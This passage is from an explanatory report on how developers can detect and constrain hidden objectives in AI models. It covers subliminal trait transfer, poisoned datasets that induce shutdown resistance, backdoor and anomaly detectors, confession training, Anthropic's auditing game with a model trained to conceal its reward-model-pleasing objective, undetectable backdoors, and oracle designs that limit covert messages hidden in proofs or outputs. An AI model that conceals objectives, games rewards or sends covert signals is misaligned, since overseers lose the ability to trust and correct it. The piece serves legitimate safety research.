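The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. When training could adjust all the student's weights freely, the student named the cat 3% of the time. They also used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits the number of independent directions in which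 it can change the weights. With a rank of 1, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

This difference led to a dispute over whether the effect depends on LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that if the learning rate is tuned separately for each rank, the peak disappears and transfer falls steadily as the rank rises. Training all the weights can also pass on the preference, but it needs far more data. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, obtained transfer with full training in four models by building the preference into the teacher's internal activity instead of its instructions. LoRA therefore strengthens the effect but is not necessary for it.

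Penalties that keep the student's weights close to the original also strengthened transfer, even though developers often use such penalties to prevent unwanted changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favour simple solutions, and that "love cats" is a simpler way to fit the data than thousands of separate adjustments to the digits.

An overseer who tests a student in the wrong context could miss most of the effect. Nief and colleagues found that a student trained with its usual standing instructions named the wolf 50% of the time when tested with them, but only 13% of the time when tested with none. Feng and colleagues also found that some students answered "Qwen", their own name, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when they wrote a story.

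### Why the starting point matters

To check that the teacher's preference causes the effect, researchers train a control student on lists from a teacher with no preference. They also train a second control student built on a different starting model from the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires teacher and student to share a starting model. Feng and colleagues have since found weak transfer between different models.

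Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared start matters. In a simple version, the teacher and student start with the same weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step Δ = −η∇*L*(θ₀) to reduce some loss *L*, where η is a small positive number. On any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how each output responds to a small change in each weight.

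The student, still at θ₀, now takes one small step to bring its outputs on those inputs closer to the teacher's. If it reduces the squared difference, its step is ε*J*ᵀ*J*Δ for some small positive ε. To a first approximation, this changes the teacher's loss by

∇*L*(θ₀)·ε*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = −(ε/η)·‖*J*Δ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the step never makes the student worse at what the teacher learned. It makes the student better unless the teacher's outputs on those inputs did not change. The argument holds even if the inputs are unrelated to *L*. But if the student starts from different weights, the difference between the two models' outputs is no longer *J*Δ, and the conclusion does not follow.

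The theorem covers only one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the effect persists over many steps. The teacher was a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student was trained only to copy the spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

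On most steps, training pushed the student very slightly towards recognising digits. The push had an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When Kitkana and Arora removed this push from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the spare outputs just as well as before.

A teacher that is only instructed to love cats has the same weights as the student, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector because it makes the teacher's numbers easier to predict. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed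 to the student. Vectors from one model did little to help predict another model's numbers, which would explain why a student built on a different model is largely unaffected.

### Finding the trait in the data

Reading the data doesn't help much. Cloud and colleagues had language models examine the lists, and none identified the preference. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights that teacher and student share, which should weaken any meaningful link between animals and numbers. Instead, the transfer became stronger, by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. The link therefore seems to depend largely on chance features of a particular model's weights, which someone reading the data can't know.

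*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses the model itself as the detector, searching for the standing instruction that makes the data most probable. If *s*\* is the teacher's true instruction, the average loss under any instruction *s* equals a constant plus the divergence between the model's answers under *s*\* and under *s*. That divergence is smallest, at zero, when *s* = *s*\*, so with enough unfiltered data the true instruction fits best.

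Someone who already suspects the right instruction needs very little data to confirm it. The average loss per token (a short piece of text) was 0.410 under the true instruction and 0.516 under the model's default one. Over 100 tokens the difference is 10.6, so the data are typically about e^10.6, or 40,000, times as probable under the true instruction as under the default.

Without a suspected trait to test for, it is hard to search through all the sentences that might describe one. SALVE, the method of Hu and colleagues, first finds a string of numbers that works like an instruction, then asks the model to put it into words, and keeps the wording that fits the data best. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other methods, including asking a language model to propose and refine instructions, never did. SALVE sometimes found the trait even in data that had not changed the student,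 so data may carry a trait even if the student seems unaffected. The tests mostly used preferences that the teacher got from a written instruction, and preferences acquired in other ways might be harder to put into words.

### Ordinary data with surprising effects

Random numbers would look odd in most training sets, and the effect mostly stays within one family of models. Neither limit applies to the data in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026). The paper describes an automatic search for small sets of ordinary-looking requests and answers that change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and threatening the user. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism by apologising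 repeatedly.

Ye and colleagues optimised the data on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other models on each dataset. In 72% of cases, the behaviour became more common in all five. For the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, the figure was 53%. Using a different starting model therefore protects much less here than it does with lists of numbers.

They also asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the behaviour that each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, because many datasets cause several of the eight behaviours. The best language model was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets in the study happened to encourage. In 57% of cases it named the specific behaviour that the search had aimed for, compared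 with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing.

Such effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a business skills dataset that turned out, after release, to have made the model less honest. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Since reading the data is unreliable, a developer can train a trial model on it and a control model on answers to the same requests from another source, then compare the two. The datasets that Ye and colleagues built have only about 150 examples each, so training a trial model takes little compute. But the increases were often modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training on the same data, so one trial model may not be enough. The developer also has to decide which behaviours to test for, and someone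 reading the business skills data would have had no reason to test for dishonesty.

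## Inspecting the model, and testing the inspectors

Comparing answers works only if somebody picks the right feature, context or behaviour to compare. A developer with access to the model itself can look for a hidden objective more directly, by examining the computation behind an answer, asking the model what it was trying to do, or letting investigators search however they like. These methods also need testing, because when an inspector finds nothing, it may be that the model has no hidden objective or that the method failed to detect it.

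### Flagging answers that arise for unusual reasons

Paul Christiano proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection* in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The cameras may show a diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has left a fake or tampered with the cameras, and the predicted picture is the same in each case.

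The proposal starts with cases where the diamond certainly stayed in place. The overseer works out how the model makes its prediction in those cases and calls this the *normal reason*. When a new prediction shows a diamond, the overseer checks whether the normal reason explains it, and investigates if it doesn't. The overseer doesn't need to know beforehand what kind of theft to look for.

More formally, let *f*(*x*) be a number computed from the model's output on input *x*, such as how strongly it predicts a picture of a diamond. Let E[*f*] be the average of *f* over a trusted set *D*. For a new input *x*\*, the overseer wants to know how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the same causes that make *f* vary within *D*. A standard anomaly detector flags unusual inputs, whereas this one flags unusual processing, which can occur even on an ordinary input. It can also pass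 a strange input if the model handles it normally.

In 2022 ARC had no precise definition of an "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that nobody would be able to find the explanations the plan needs. Practical detectors use statistical substitutes for explanations. Researchers usually test these detectors on *backdoors*, hidden rules that make a model behave differently when its input contains a particular *trigger*. Researchers who plant a backdoor know exactly which answers it produced, so they can check the detector's results. The detector also receives the triggered input, and ARC expects detecting a backdoor this way to be radically easier than finding one before anyone has used the trigger.

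### What the detectors have achieved

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained most of their detectors on the model's *activations* (the numbers a network computes while producing an answer) for easy Alice questions. They then tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob's answers when the questions were harder and the names were new.

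The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. On arithmetic, the detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.97, depending on the task and the model. On judging a text's sentiment, they averaged about 0.5 for both models, although both had learned Bob's rule. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and those that relied on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same ones.

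Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights at random. For each copy *w*, they measure the loss ℓ on a trusted example *z* and on the new input *x* paired with the original model's own answer *ŷ*. The score is

average over trusted *z* of Corr(ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)),

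where the correlation runs over the copies. If two answers depend on the same parts of the network, the same nudges should disturb both. A low score means that no trusted example accounts for the answer.

| Backdoor in a small language model | Best activation-based detector (AUROC) | Correlation method (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger phrase | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Trigger is a biography of a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
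| Backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Keenan and colleagues explain this success geometrically. A backdoor that damaged ordinary answers would soon be noticed, so it has to use directions in which the weights can change without affecting those answers. Small weight changes in these directions disturb the backdoor's answers and leave the trusted ones almost unchanged. In real networks, the directions that affect the two kinds of answers are only partly separate.

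On image classifiers, the method scored 0.93 and the best alternative 0.83, on a scale where 1 means a defence disables the backdoor without harming ordinary accuracy and 0.5 means it achieves nothing. The method's score fell to 0.63 when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. Keenan and colleagues also chose the alarm threshold that gave the best score. A defender could do this only by already knowing which inputs carried the trigger.

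A detector can also look for hidden behaviour without being given an input that contains the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost never contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 5,180 other prompts and see where the activations differ most.

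One of their suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the average difference was 204 standard deviations above its normal level. On related prompts that did not trigger the behaviour, it was still 3.7 standard deviations above. This smaller rise is useful because a general collection of prompts is likely to mention Harry Potter even if nobody thought of the trigger.

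All these detectors need a contrast between normal and abnormal processing, and the Monday model may not provide one. If it favours the cheap monitor every week, a trusted set of its sound recommendations will contain only ones that favour that monitor, and the preference will count as part of the normal reason for its recommendations. A copy trained on the model's activations would also learn the preference if ordinary research questions trigger it. These detectors are better suited to a model that behaves well until something changes, such as Christiano's example of a model that makes honest predictions during training in order to survive and gives false ones after deployment.

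A monitor trained on a known kind of misbehaviour does not need a normal reason to compare against. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that activations often reveal reward hacking while the text still looks harmless, so a monitor can raise an alarm before the model finishes its answer. But developers have to know which misbehaviour to look for.

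### Asking the model

Asking the model what it was trying to do would be simpler, if we could trust the reply. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make replies more trustworthy by training GPT-4.1 to admit trivial mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, 770 in all. In one, the model answers correctly and, when the user asks whether the answer was true, confirms it. In the other, it gives a false answer and admits this when asked. None of the conversations used in this *self-report fine-tuning* mention hidden objectives.

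They then gave the model long tasks, along with standing instructions to pursue a hidden objective and keep it secret. In one task, the model had to arrange flights for conference visitors, and its hidden objective was to book only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective without the training, but nearly always admitted it after the training, and it confessed falsely in at most 1% of the runs that had no hidden objective. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that are genuine, rose from 0 to 0.98. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when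 its instructions offered an innocent objective to confess to instead. The trained model still pursued the hidden objectives about as successfully as before.

Two further experiments suggest why honesty about school questions carried over. When Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit false answers they had written for it, it revealed no details on any task. It apparently had to learn to produce the mistakes as well as admit them. In the second experiment, they used hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to say what it believed about those answers preserved much of the carry-over, while training it to say what was true removed most of it. So the model seems to have learned to report its own view of what it had done.

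Part of the effect may have occurred because the training made the model worse at following its standing instructions, which included an order to keep the objective secret. When a user request conflicted with those instructions, the model followed the instructions 61% of the time after the training, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation.

A more serious limitation is that the model could read its objective in its instructions, whereas it might not be able to describe a preference it acquired in training. The Monday model could sincerely say that it chose the most informative experiment it could think of.

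### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI has built self-reports into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model answers a request and then writes a *confession*, which a grader scores only for honesty. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model must report how well it followed explicit and implicit instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was uncertain about. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that OpenAI used this procedure with GPT-5 25% of the time in an otherwise ordinary training run.

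The separate reward might keep the confession honest. Suppose a model cheats on a coding test and earns one point. If a single grader scored the answer and the confession together, the model could lose that point by admitting it cheated, and training would favour denial. With separate rewards, the model keeps the point whatever it confesses, and an honest admission earns another. Ordinary rewards, as OpenAI notes in a January 2026 follow-up, combine honesty with correctness, completeness and other qualities.

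In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both disobeyed its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Dividing that figure by the rate at which it disobeyed gives the share of its misbehaviour that it concealed, which would be about 9% if it disobeyed in half of all cases and 44% if it disobeyed in a tenth.

The incentive also works only if the grader can recognise an honest confession. OpenAI's examples are hacking a test, sandbagging and violating instructions, which often leave evidence. But the Monday model violates no instruction when it picks a sound experiment that favours the cheap monitor. If the confession must also cover hidden preferences, a denial is as hard to check as the claim that a cat picture contains no message, so the reward can't favour true denials over false ones. The hope is that honesty learned on checkable confessions carries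 over to uncheckable ones, as honesty about school questions carried over to hidden objectives.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In an *alignment audit*, investigators search a model for undesired objectives by any means available. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked four teams to find it.

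Marks and colleagues first invented 52 faults in *reward models*, the models that imitate human judgements and supply the rewards in much of a chatbot's training. One invented fault was scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Another was scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. The researchers had a language model write paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents that presented these faults as real, and trained Haiku on those documents. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach Haiku to exploit 47 of the 52 faults.

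Haiku also began to exploit the other five, and new faults described in news articles in its prompt. Marks and colleagues concluded that the model now did whatever it believed reward models liked, a form of the reward-seeking described earlier. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain why it exploited other faults too. At first the model sometimes admitted its objective when asked, so the researchers trained it to keep the objective secret.

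The teams knew nothing about the objective or how the model had acquired it. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to the supposed faults and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Internal features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Internal features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
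| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find the objective | over 14 | over 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into many *features*, each active on certain kinds of text. Team 1's only active researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these features was also active on the invented documents about reward models, which made up only about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in a sample (0.01%).

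Team 2 started from the model's odd behaviour, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer, and followed related features to the same documents. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answer as a private note that broke off at "I should remember not to mention". The model's continuations mentioned reward models and an invented Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found a document through a recurring fictional name instead. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

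The sparse autoencoders' contribution is less clear. Anthropic later put Team 1's sentence into a simple search engine that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the invented documents came 20th. That search didn't use the audited model, so Team 1's success doesn't prove that the features revealed hidden knowledge.

The features worked in some cases where the search failed. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. A search for similar text found only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model faults. Switching those features on and off changed whether the model added the chocolate.

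The times in the table are a poor guide to which tools work best. Teams 1 and 2 were a single team until one member found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake, and the organisers split the team. Team 4 had less access than the others, but it was also the only team from outside Anthropic. Chance and false leads also affected the times. The model often added atomic numbers and national populations to its answers, and some teams spent time searching these for encoded messages.

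All the teams had visibly odd behaviour to investigate, such as chocolate in an omelette. The Monday model's recommendations contain nothing visibly odd, and there may be no document stating its preference in either its training data or its weights.

### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data. They used the original documents but replaced the later training with a simpler method, which shows the model pairs of answers and reinforces the better one in each pair. The model again exploited faults it had not been trained to exploit.

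The replicated model revealed less about the faults than the original did. Marks and colleagues had some success on the original with two methods that avoid the model's usual role as an assistant. When they let the model write the user's side of a conversation as well, 1.2% of the conversations revealed something about the faults. When they had it complete a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour, the rate was 11.4%. After training to resist questioning, the replicated model revealed almost nothing under either method, although its training had not included them.

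The model's internals were more informative. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents to examine the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One feature was active on the documents and also when the model exploited several quite different faults, for instance by recommending films or using needless decimal places. But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor might have overlooked it. The researchers did not run a blind audit and are unsure whether the feature would have helped in one.

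Haselhorst and colleagues have since assembled a broader set of test cases. It includes backdoors from several research groups, a model that sandbags on multiple-choice tests, another that learned to subvert coding tests, and two Chinese models that may censor political topics. Every model gets the same prompts, so prompts close to one model's trigger serve as controls for the others.

### What no inspector can guarantee

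Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used cryptography to prove in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect. One construction uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a rule to a classifier that reverses its answer whenever the input carries a valid signature. An inspector who can only query the classifier would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the reversal. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe.

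An inspector who can read the whole model might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second construction. Even that inspector could not detect it, assuming that a certain problem related to high-dimensional lattices is hard. The construction covers a simple learning method based on random features, not language models. UK AISI asks whether such results would still hold if a model's high-level reasoning were a small circuit, since most encryption needs large circuits.

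In later work (2025), Goldwasser and others showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The simplest case is a task whose correct answer is a linear function *g* of the input, so that *g*(*x* + *r*) − *g*(*r*) = *g*(*x*). To find *g*(*x*), the user picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the inputs come from a finite set that wraps round, like the hours on a clock, each question on its own is random and will almost never contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the difference is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over several values of *r* is almost certainly right.

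The 2025 results cover tasks whose true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. A version that needs more computation cleans the whole model if a few simple wave patterns account for much of the true function. Both assumptions are about the task, so they don't depend on how the attacker built the model. But nobody knows of a comparable structure in research advice.

Christiano and colleagues (2024) relate defence to learning. In their game, an attacker takes a function from a known class and changes its value on one trigger but almost nowhere else. The defender receives the changed function and an input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger. The main assumption is that the trigger is random, so the attacker can't choose a convenient one.

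Any class of functions that people can learn efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. The defender learns a fresh copy from the suspect function's answers to random inputs. The copy almost certainly doesn't learn the response to the trigger, so the two functions give different answers on it. Haselhorst and colleagues do something similar when they train a clean model to imitate a suspect model's activations. For general programs of reasonable size, efficient defence is impossible if *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a strong way of scrambling a program so that it still works but hides how it works. With unlimited computing power, whether a class can be defended depends on much the same measure of its complexity as whether it can be learned. According to UK AISI, a central open problem is to find a natural class that people can defend efficiently but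 cannot learn efficiently.

These theorems concern a rare trigger, planted in the worst case by a skilled attacker. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a signature scheme. But a defence against rare triggers does not protect against a preference that affects ordinary answers, because a fresh copy learned from those answers would have the same preference.

### Designing a fair test

No inspection can be complete, so developers need to know how often a particular method fails. Organisers can test a method on models in which they have planted an objective, because they then know the right answer. The inspectors must not know what the objective is or whether a given model has one, so the organisers also have to include clean models, which have no planted objective. The auditing game had no clean models, and its teams knew they were looking for concerning behaviour, so it could not measure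 how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a clean model.

The clean models need similar training to the others, or an inspector may detect traces of the training that planted the objective instead of the objective itself. In the auditing game, two teams noticed that the model behaved as if the year were 2025, a side effect of the dates in the invented documents. Johnston and colleagues found a similar shortcut in an earlier version of their test, which used one name for each kind of behaviour. Detectors often did much better on that version, apparently because they were detecting the name.

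It takes many clean models to establish that an inspector has a low false-alarm rate. If an inspector raises no alarms in a test on 20 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models without a false alarm.

That much precision is necessary because hidden objectives may be rare. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has a hidden objective, and a method catches 98% of those agents. Among 100,000 agents, it catches 98 of the 100 that have one.

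| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 99,900 clean agents | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 50% |

Keenan and colleagues mention a 5% false-alarm rate as a possible setting for a detector, and the highest rate Li and colleagues found for their interrogations was 1%. A method with a 1% false-alarm rate would get an F1 score of 0.98 in a test where half the agents have a hidden objective, but 0.16 in this population.

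A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the first check has a 1% false-alarm rate, and the developer re-examines all 1,097 flagged agents with an independent method that also catches 98% of hidden objectives but has a 5% false-alarm rate. About 96 agents with hidden objectives and 50 without would remain flagged, so about two thirds of the alarms would be correct. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation-based monitor first and then their own method, which takes more compute. Combining two activation-based detectors would probably help less, since Johnston and colleagues found that they mostly draw the same distinctions.

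### Planted objectives and natural ones

A method that passes a fair test may still miss objectives that nobody planted. Planted objectives tend to be strong, because researchers train until the behaviour is obvious. A preference that arises by itself may be weak, and Johnston and colleagues found that weaker quirks were generally harder to detect. A planted backdoor also switches on and off, so a detector can compare the two states, whereas a natural preference may influence every answer a little.

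Planted objectives are usually easy to put into words as well. In the auditing game, the training data described the objective, and Marks and colleagues warn that this probably made it easier for the model to state and for auditors to find. Li and colleagues wrote their objective into the prompt. A side objective that arose naturally might be a set of habits that can't be traced to a single feature or described in a sentence.

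Natural objectives may be easier to find in one respect, because a model that picked up a preference by accident may never have learned to hide it. Marks and colleagues trained their model specifically to resist questioning, and before that training it sometimes revealed its objective.

The same doubts apply to the planted-objective test that Pfau and Irving propose for their randomising game. Developers could reduce these doubts by also testing on faults that arose by accident, such as the dishonesty that a business skills dataset caused in Claude Opus 4.7. They could give that model, alongside versions trained without the dataset, to auditors who had never heard of the fault. But such tests can include only faults that somebody has already found, and those are probably the easier ones to find.

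## Limiting how far the system can choose

An overseer who can't tell whether a model has a hidden objective can still limit what the model could achieve with one. The overseer can permit so few answers that the choice among them hardly matters, or keep the model's answers close to those of a trusted source. Either measure makes the model less useful.

### A machine that answers with one bit

The *provability oracle* is the extreme case. People choose a theorem and write it in the language of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. The machine looks for a proof and passes it to a verifier, a simple program that outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the equipment, so nobody reads the proof.

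A machine could hide a message in the many free choices a proof contains, such as the order of the steps and the names of the variables. These choices don't affect the verifier's output, which is either 1 or 0. People can trust a 1 whatever the machine's aims, because only a valid proof produces it. People learn less from a 0, since the machine may have found a proof and withheld it. By withholding some proofs and not others, the machine could still send up to one bit per theorem.

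The verifier matters more than the narrow output. If people asked the machine which of two policies is better for the world, the answer would again be one bit, but nobody could check it. A machine with a hidden objective could name whichever policy served that objective.

The usual objection to the provability oracle is that it is safe but nearly useless. AI safety researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need, because most of their work is finding the right thing to prove. The oracle might advance some fields of mathematics by decades but AI safety by only a few weeks. It would be more useful if it could also suggest theorems, but then it would have many free choices in what to suggest.

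### Short lists of permitted answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs that give up less. They define an *oracle* as an AI that can act only by answering questions. They assume the worst case, in which some possible message would get people to release the oracle, and release would bring it the highest possible reward.

A *low-bandwidth oracle* has to choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe, such as all messages below a certain length. Its reward must depend only on its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

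Using several oracles can bring this danger back. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

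The Monday recommendations already come from a short list of six candidates, each of which is safe. The harm comes from the slant across forty picks. Rewarding each week separately would remove one reason for the system to plan across weeks, but it can habitually favour the cheap monitor without planning.

Another suggestion from Armstrong and O'Rourke would help the team more. They propose scoring an oracle that picks research projects by funding both its choice and a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice did. If the Monday team also ran an experiment drawn at random from all six candidates each week, about twenty of the forty randomly drawn experiments would favour the cheap monitor. Comparing them with the recommended experiments would reveal the slant, but the team would have to run twice as many experiments.

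### Predictions that earn reward only when nobody reads them

The *counterfactual oracle*, from the same paper, can give answers of any length. When people read the answer, as they usually do, the oracle gets no reward. In an *erasure*, which happens occasionally and at random, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. The oracle therefore has nothing to gain from manipulating its readers.

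Suppose the question is a company's future profit *F*, the oracle answers *o*, and the score is −(*F* − *o*)². The average score over erasures is

−Var(*F*) − (E[*F*] − *o*)².

The oracle can't affect the variance, so its one best answer is *o* = E[*F*], the average profit when nobody reads the prediction. It can choose freely only within the tolerance ε. Shifting the answer by *d* adds *d*² to the expected loss, so a tolerance of 0.0001 lets the oracle shift a probability by 0.01 in either direction.

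Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that were erased before anyone saw them, but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what each company would earn if nobody saw the prediction.

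The method works only for outcomes that an automatic system can measure. To learn whether a medical treatment works, people must test the treatment after an erasure. The question "Which experiment should we run?" has no measurable outcome, but the Monday team could ask for a forecast of each candidate's result. It would run all six experiments after an erasure and make its own choice of experiment when there is no erasure. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question, or the first may predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

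### Encryption with only one valid output

Cryptographers have studied a very similar problem. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) considers an attacker who secretly replaces an encryption program with one that leaks the user's secret key through its output. The output still decrypts normally, so users notice nothing.

The attack exploits the random numbers that most encryption methods use. The attacker builds a second key into the substitute program. For each message, the program picks a random number for which the encrypted text, combined with the attacker's key, gives the next bit of the user's key. After 128 messages, the attacker has all of a 128-bit key. Without the attacker's key, even someone who knows the user's key can't distinguish these outputs from those of the genuine program. Seven bits of randomness per message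 are enough for the attack. Bellare and colleagues call the risk of letting a program pick its own random numbers "the danger of choice".

Their defence is a method with *unique ciphertexts*. For any key, message and position in the conversation, the receiving program accepts at most one encrypted text as that message. If the substitute's output always decrypts correctly, it must be that one text, which is also what the honest program would have sent. The outputs are identical, so the substitution reveals nothing. (A counter takes the place of the random number, so that repeated messages still look different.)

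Even if the honest program is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, a program substituted for it could choose among any other outputs the receiver accepts. Similarly, setting a language model to always give its most probable answer removes randomness but leaves the choice of answer open, because training could have made any other acceptable answer the most probable one.

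A program could still leak the key through the timing of its outputs, or through random numbers elsewhere in the system. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015) replied in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* that the result depends on an implicit assumption that severely limits the attacker. The proof needs the output to decrypt correctly every time, and if users tolerate one failure in a million messages, the program can choose which message fails.

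A few AI tasks have only one correct answer, such as listing the prime factors of a number in increasing order. For most other tasks, an overseer could demand the acceptable answer that comes first alphabetically, but usually couldn't check that no earlier answer was acceptable.

### Picking at random from the best answers

When the system must be able to give many different answers, the overseer can limit how much more often it gives any one of them than a trusted source would. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* for this purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash.

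Let *D* be a trusted distribution, such as the answers skilled people would give. The quantilizer ranks the answers by visible reward, keeps the top fraction *q* of *D*, and picks from that fraction at random in the same proportions as *D*. With *q* = 1/100, it gives one of the top 1% of answers those people would give. With *q* = 1, it imitates them.

An answer inside the top fraction has probability *D*(*y*)/*q*, and an answer outside it has probability zero. (An answer on the boundary falls between the two.) So the quantilizer's distribution *Q* satisfies *Q*(*y*) ≤ *D*(*y*)/*q* for every answer. Let *c*(*y*) be any cost that is never negative. Then

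E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*y*)·*c*(*y*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*y*)/*q*)·*c*(*y*) = E_D[*c*]/*q*.

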